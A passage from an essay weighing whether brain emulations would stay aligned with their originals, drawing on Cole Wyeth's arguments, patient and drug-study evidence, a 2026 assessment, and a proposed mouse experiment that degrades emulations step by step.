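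Cole Wyeth, an AI alignment researcher, made a more detailed case in 2025. He argues that a stronger agent can be aligned with a weaker one, because a faster copy of your own brain would be more capable than you and still share your goals. He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original and would protect them if it became powerful. He also thinks that some people, though not everyone, could agree almost perfectly with their emulations, but that the two would drift apart over time unless someone took steps to prevent it. He concedes that an emulation could turn against its original if it were tortured, or if it were run 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane, but he expects a competent project to avoid both.

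Wyeth also counts a program that learns to imitate a person as a kind of upload. Evidence from patients is of little use for judging such programs, because the programs' errors need not resemble damage to a brain.

His argument about brain emulations assumes that the copying has succeeded, while patients are evidence about what happens if it has not quite succeeded. His weaker claim holds up fairly well. Lockwood's patients with ventromedial damage worked less to help a stranger than other people did, but they still worked a good deal, so caring "at least a little" seems to survive quite serious injury. His stronger claim does not hold up, because EVR's family and employers could not have relied on him to look after their interests, even though he meant them no harm.

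In discussion with critics, Wyeth proposed emulating more than ten people at first, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones could restrain any who turned out to be dangerous. This is a sensible precaution against choosing a bad original, but it works less well against a fault in the method, because every emulation would share it. Evidence from dopamine agonists suggests that the plan might still work for a while even if the emulations shared a fault, since most people taking one of these drugs in Weintraub's survey had no impulse control disorder. But Corvol's study suggests that after five years people without one might be in the minority.

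The 2026 assessment doubts the whole approach for two reasons. It argues that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's. Patients provide no evidence on the second point, because nobody has ever been in those circumstances.

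### An experiment on mice

The two main positions predict different results if someone makes an emulation gradually less accurate. According to the 2026 assessment, builders will probably need at least one complete mouse brain, and plausibly many, before they attempt a human one, so mice are the obvious subjects for testing this.

Researchers would test each living mouse many times to learn how much its behavior normally varied from day to day. They could measure its ability to learn mazes, and its temperament by how it treated pups, cage-mates and intruders. After scanning its brain, they would run the best emulation they could make and then add errors in small steps. They would record the amount of error at which the emulation's maze learning left the mouse's normal range (E₁) and the amount at which its temperament did (E₂).

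If emulation is close to all-or-nothing, E₁ and E₂ should be about equal, and the emulated mouse should collapse soon after either. If Benson-Tilsen is right, E₂ should be much smaller than E₁, and in the range between them the mouse would be as clever as before but treat other mice differently. The best emulation might already be in that range before anyone added an error. E₂ could also be larger than E₁, in which case the mouse would lose ability before its character changed, and the builders would have a warning.

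The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with random errors, shared errors, and errors in the learning rules, because the answer could differ for each. They would also need to measure temperament about as precisely as maze learning. A crude measure would make each mouse's normal range look wide, so E₂ would be too large and the emulation would look safer than it was. Mice do not make promises or handle other people's money, so even a clear result would leave some doubt about humans. Monkeys would be a closer test, and the 2026 assessment suggests that cautious builders might want to include them.
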